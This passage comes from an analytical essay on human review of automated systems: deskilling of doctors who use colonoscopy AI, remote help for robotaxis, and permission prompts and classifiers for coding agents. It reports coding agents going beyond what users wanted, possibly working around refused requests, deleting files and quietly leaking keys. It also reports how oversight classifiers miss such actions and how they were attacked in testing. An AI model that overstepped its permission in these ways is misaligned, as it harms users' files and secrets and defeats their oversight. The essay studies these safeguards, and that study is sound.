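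Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate *with* AI in Budzyń and colleagues' study was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before the tool arrived. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but one would expect the AI to raise the rate. In a study of US veterans' hospitals described in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI tool and fell slightly at the others. A change in the Polish patients or working conditions could explain why detection was low both with and without AI after the tool arrived. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less attentive in all their examinations, and the AI may have made up for only part of this.

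Some of the fall may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the study doesn't show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, it did not do so by making practice rare, as Bainbridge described, because the doctors performed more colonoscopies than before and still did nearly half of them without AI. More likely, they got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and searched less actively when there were none. A reviewer could also start searching less actively long before any skill fades, for instance by assuming that the trigger has already found everything important.

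### Attempts to repeat the finding

In the most direct follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill. They tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

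| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the periods before AI and after its removal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether, so any harm may disappear once doctors stop using the tool entirely.

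This rebuttal is weaker than it seems. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI also did not improve their detection while they had it. They may have largely ignored it, and so never come to rely on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

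A Japanese study is closer to the Polish conditions because its doctors worked both with and without AI over the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 matched patients at one centre over three years and found no decline in detection during examinations without AI. Doctors with high initial detection rates seemed to improve. However, ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

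The Japanese results also started an argument about how AI affects doctors' attention. In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East note that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI. They suggest that the AI's marks distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the cancers were few and averaged about 2 cm across, too large for a doctor to overlook because of AI, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. They also consider the existing studies of skill loss too varied to support a firm conclusion. Budzyń and colleagues now describe their study as a source of hypotheses and want rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

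### Practice without the AI

Hospitals can guard against skill loss before that question is settled. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors who hand part of a task to a reliable tool may be using their attention better elsewhere. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

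In the Dutch screening scheme, such practice would require fairly little extra reading. If radiologists also read a random tenth of the mammograms that the AI was confident about, the saving in readings would fall from 38% to about 34%. These readings would keep radiologists familiar with ordinary mammograms and serve as random checks on the AI. They would do less to preserve skill at recognising cancer, since fewer than one in 100 of these mammograms would contain any.

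## Records from robotaxis and coding agents

Companies that run robotaxis and coding agents have records of millions of decisions in ordinary use, but they have no equivalent of interval cancers to reveal the cases they missed. Robotaxis send their queries to staff whose whole job is to answer them, while coding agents interrupt users who are doing other work.

### How a robotaxi asks for help

When the driving software of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a shared pool of remote staff. One of them looks at the scene and offers advice, which the software can accept or reject. The staff do not watch the cars between requests, and they do not steer them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million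 miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

That is one person for about 43 vehicles, and the vehicles drive about 340 miles for each hour one person works. These figures put only a loose limit on the query rate. If each answer takes 30 seconds, staff who are busy half the time answer one request per 5.7 miles driven, and staff who are busy 5% of the time answer one per 57 miles.

### What seven companies told the Senate

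In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help. All seven withheld the figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Their letters, in a file that opens with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026), give some details of staffing and delay.

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds | Typical shift | Location of staff |
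|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | not given | 12 hours | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | 7¾ hours | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 to staff, 80 back | not given | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 | not given | United States |
| Tesla | not given | 7½ hours of active work | Texas, California |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | 9 hours | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | at worst 333 | not given | United States |

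Only Waymo said how many people it had on duty. It declined to give its rules on how many vehicles one person may support, or to describe any crashes or near misses that remote advice had contributed to. It called this information confidential and said competitors could use it.

Waymo also argues in its letter that the number of requests matters little, because the car resolves the vast majority itself before anyone answers. Some requests only check whether the car is clean or still occupied. A car may also send a request as an extra precaution when it could confidently proceed. These are good reasons not to judge a car by its query rate alone. A more useful number would be the share of requests in which a person's answer changed the car's plan, which is close to trigger precision. Markey had also asked for that number, but Waymo withheld it.

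Waymo said that requests per mile have fallen over time, and Motional's figures suggest how this can happen. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6% after the cars got better at changing lanes and steering around things. The smaller share doesn't establish that the rate of such requests fell, because if total interactions had grown fifteenfold, people would be helping with just as many obstacles as before.

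The delays in the table cover only the time a signal takes to travel. At 30 miles an hour, a car moves about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal if someone were steering it remotely. For a stationary car that needs advice, the wait for a free person matters more. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but waits could still be much longer at busy times. Zoox guards against this by tracking how busy its staff are and, when they are overloaded, making fewer robotaxis available.

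The companies also describe measures against fatigue. May Mobility, for example, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Waymo lets staff leave the pool whenever they are tired. None of the letters gives the error rate at the start and end of a shift, which would show whether such measures are enough.

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The car had asked for help when it should have, but its own check failed to catch the worker's error.

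### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A company spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of one power failure. Because the failure raised the same question in so many cars, requests spiked and a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams, and some stopped in the middle of intersections. One resident told Fortune that five were crowding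 the junction outside his apartment. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

The delays also affected emergency services. San Francisco's filing to the state regulator cites three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response, along with long waits for 911 dispatchers. According to a summary by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders trying to get stalled cars moved.

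It is hard to tell from the published numbers why the backlog grew so large. If all 7,000 crossings had led to requests that each took a full minute to answer, the work would have taken about 117 hours, which 11 people could do between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo had about 70 people on duty worldwide two months later. Perhaps most of the requests came within a short period, or each took much longer than a minute, or stuck cars sent repeated requests. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, which may have cut some cars off from help. More staff would fix only some of these problems.

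Waymo was slow to provide the data that could settle this. At a regulator's conference in January, it would not say how many of its vehicles had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The Voice reports that a judge reprimanded the company for withholding data about the stoppages as a trade secret.

### More context or more staff

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars make fewer requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. Now it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

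This is better than raising the threshold for a query, which would make each car less cautious about everything. Nearly all the cars were sending the same query, so one answer could serve hundreds of them. In the cost model, such an answer has a very high V, the saving on later cases. But this only works if the queries are alike and someone quickly recognises their common cause. After an earthquake, no single message would help every car, because one might face a cracked road, another a fallen power line and a third a crowd of people.

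Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the earthquake scenario. He told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

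In Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and suggested that giving the cars more freedom to act could have resolved the jams. The 7,000 successful crossings partly support this view, since they suggest that many of the confirmation checks were unnecessary. But they don't show what the cars would have done at the junctions where they stopped, which may have been harder.

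### Closed lanes and hand signals

Cars that ask for human help too rarely don't form a queue, so the failure is harder to see. On 17 November, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported a state order that followed Waymo cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

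If the cars entered the closed lanes without asking anyone, the trigger missed those cases. If they asked and got bad advice, as the car near the school bus did, the reviewer was partly at fault. A better trigger would help only with the first problem. Waymo can tell the two apart because it logs every exchange between its cars and its staff, but a count of requests wouldn't be enough to do so. A falling query rate could mean that the cars have learned to handle construction zones or that they have stopped noticing them.

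### Prompts that users almost always approve

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Whether it asked depended mostly on the type of action, so both familiar and unfamiliar commands could trigger a prompt. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these prompts but only 61% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task.

The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 200 of the 208 daily queries in the earlier company example, or 96%. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence, because it measured how people responded to commands that were known to be dangerous. The lower approval rate for plans shows that users are willing to say no, but many of the rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since someone who rejects a plan may just prefer another approach.

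Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing every shell command. Another 43% had a rule allowing any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

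These settings reduce the query rate without making the trigger better at picking out harmful actions. A user who allows all Python programs because they are tired of approving test runs will no longer get a prompt when one of those programs deletes a database.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts an agent's actions into three tiers:

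1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions covered by a user's narrow allow-rules, but auto mode suspends the very broad ones.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

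The classifier is itself a language model. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker could hide instructions. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

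Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At the company with 10,000 actions a day, these rates would mean about 48 blocks a day, of which 8 would be correct. That is a precision of 17%, compared with 3.8% for the company's own trigger. The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also leave out any overreach that nobody noticed, since they came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

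In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A novelty detector wouldn't solve this, because both the request and the command may be familiar. A short question could establish what the user meant.

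When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed, or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if no user is present. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks by mistake, so ordinary work should rarely trigger this fallback. The fallback is a useful safeguard against an agent that keeps trying something forbidden, but it doesn't protect against a single harmful action that the classifier allows.

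Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples, and the classifier's miss rate on those attacks later fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Harm in the flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

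These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions are flagged too. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for instance, actions that auto mode had blocked made harmless sessions look suspicious. Both rates also leave out harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

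The users may differ too. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced or had better backups. They may also have given the agent longer and riskier tasks, in which case the comparison understates the benefit. The change of default in August allows a fairer test because it moved many people who had not chosen auto mode into it. Comparing all their sessions before and after the change would avoid much of the problem, though newer models released in the same months could also affect the result.

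### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted more often during complex tasks.

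This suggests that some users stop approving each step and instead watch for signs of trouble, which they must notice without a prompt telling them when to look. An interruption also shows only that the user wanted to change something, possibly as a matter of taste. Settings may explain part of the shift as well. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text reposted by The Greek Courier, points out that new users start with manual approval and may take a while to configure the tool as they like it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually trusting from the start.

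The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. A user may well see a mistake happen in a 45-second stretch, but few would follow every step for 45 minutes.

*Claude Code Auto Mode* (ai-agent-economy) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. The agent asks these questions when it judges that it needs help, so they are closer to asking only about unfamiliar inputs than a prompt before every command is. But counting them doesn't show how often the agent should have asked and didn't.

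### What developers say about permission requests

Usage records don't show why someone clicked "approve". In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

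About 64% of survey respondents also said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected, and 77% said they do so when it would write or delete something or give the agent more privileges. If that is accurate, a system that asked only about unusual actions might get more careful answers. But the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were also unusual, and the testers approved most of them. The survey respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they may overestimate how careful they are.

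Refusing a request doesn't always resolve the reviewer's concern either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or worked around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that tools should let people distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, an agent told only not to read a password file could still get the password somewhere else.

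### When agents damage files

The most direct records of harm come from people who report it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, mostly from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

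User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without approval. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide, so six reports involved both problems. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. In such cases, even an alert reviewer might approve a harmful action, and asking less often would not help.

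We can't tell from the reports how dangerous it is to turn off approval. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, and about a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with checks bypassed. These similar shares don't establish that bypassing checks adds hardly any risk, because the reports cover 13 tools over two years, during which habits changed, and people who lost files after bypassing checks may be too embarrassed to report it.

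Harm that nobody notices is even less likely to appear in the reports. Among reports that made clear whether the user had noticed, 10% of users found out only later and 8% never did. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved an agent quietly leaking passwords or keys. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since security researchers don't monitor most users.

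Zhong and colleagues propose showing people what an agent has done instead of asking them to approve commands in advance. Their system, *YoloFS*, holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user can then see that a command deleted a folder, even if that wasn't clear from the command itself. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, *YoloFS* needed fewer user interactions and matched the usual success rate.

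They also tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it without help. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, so the user would have had to spot them in the final review.
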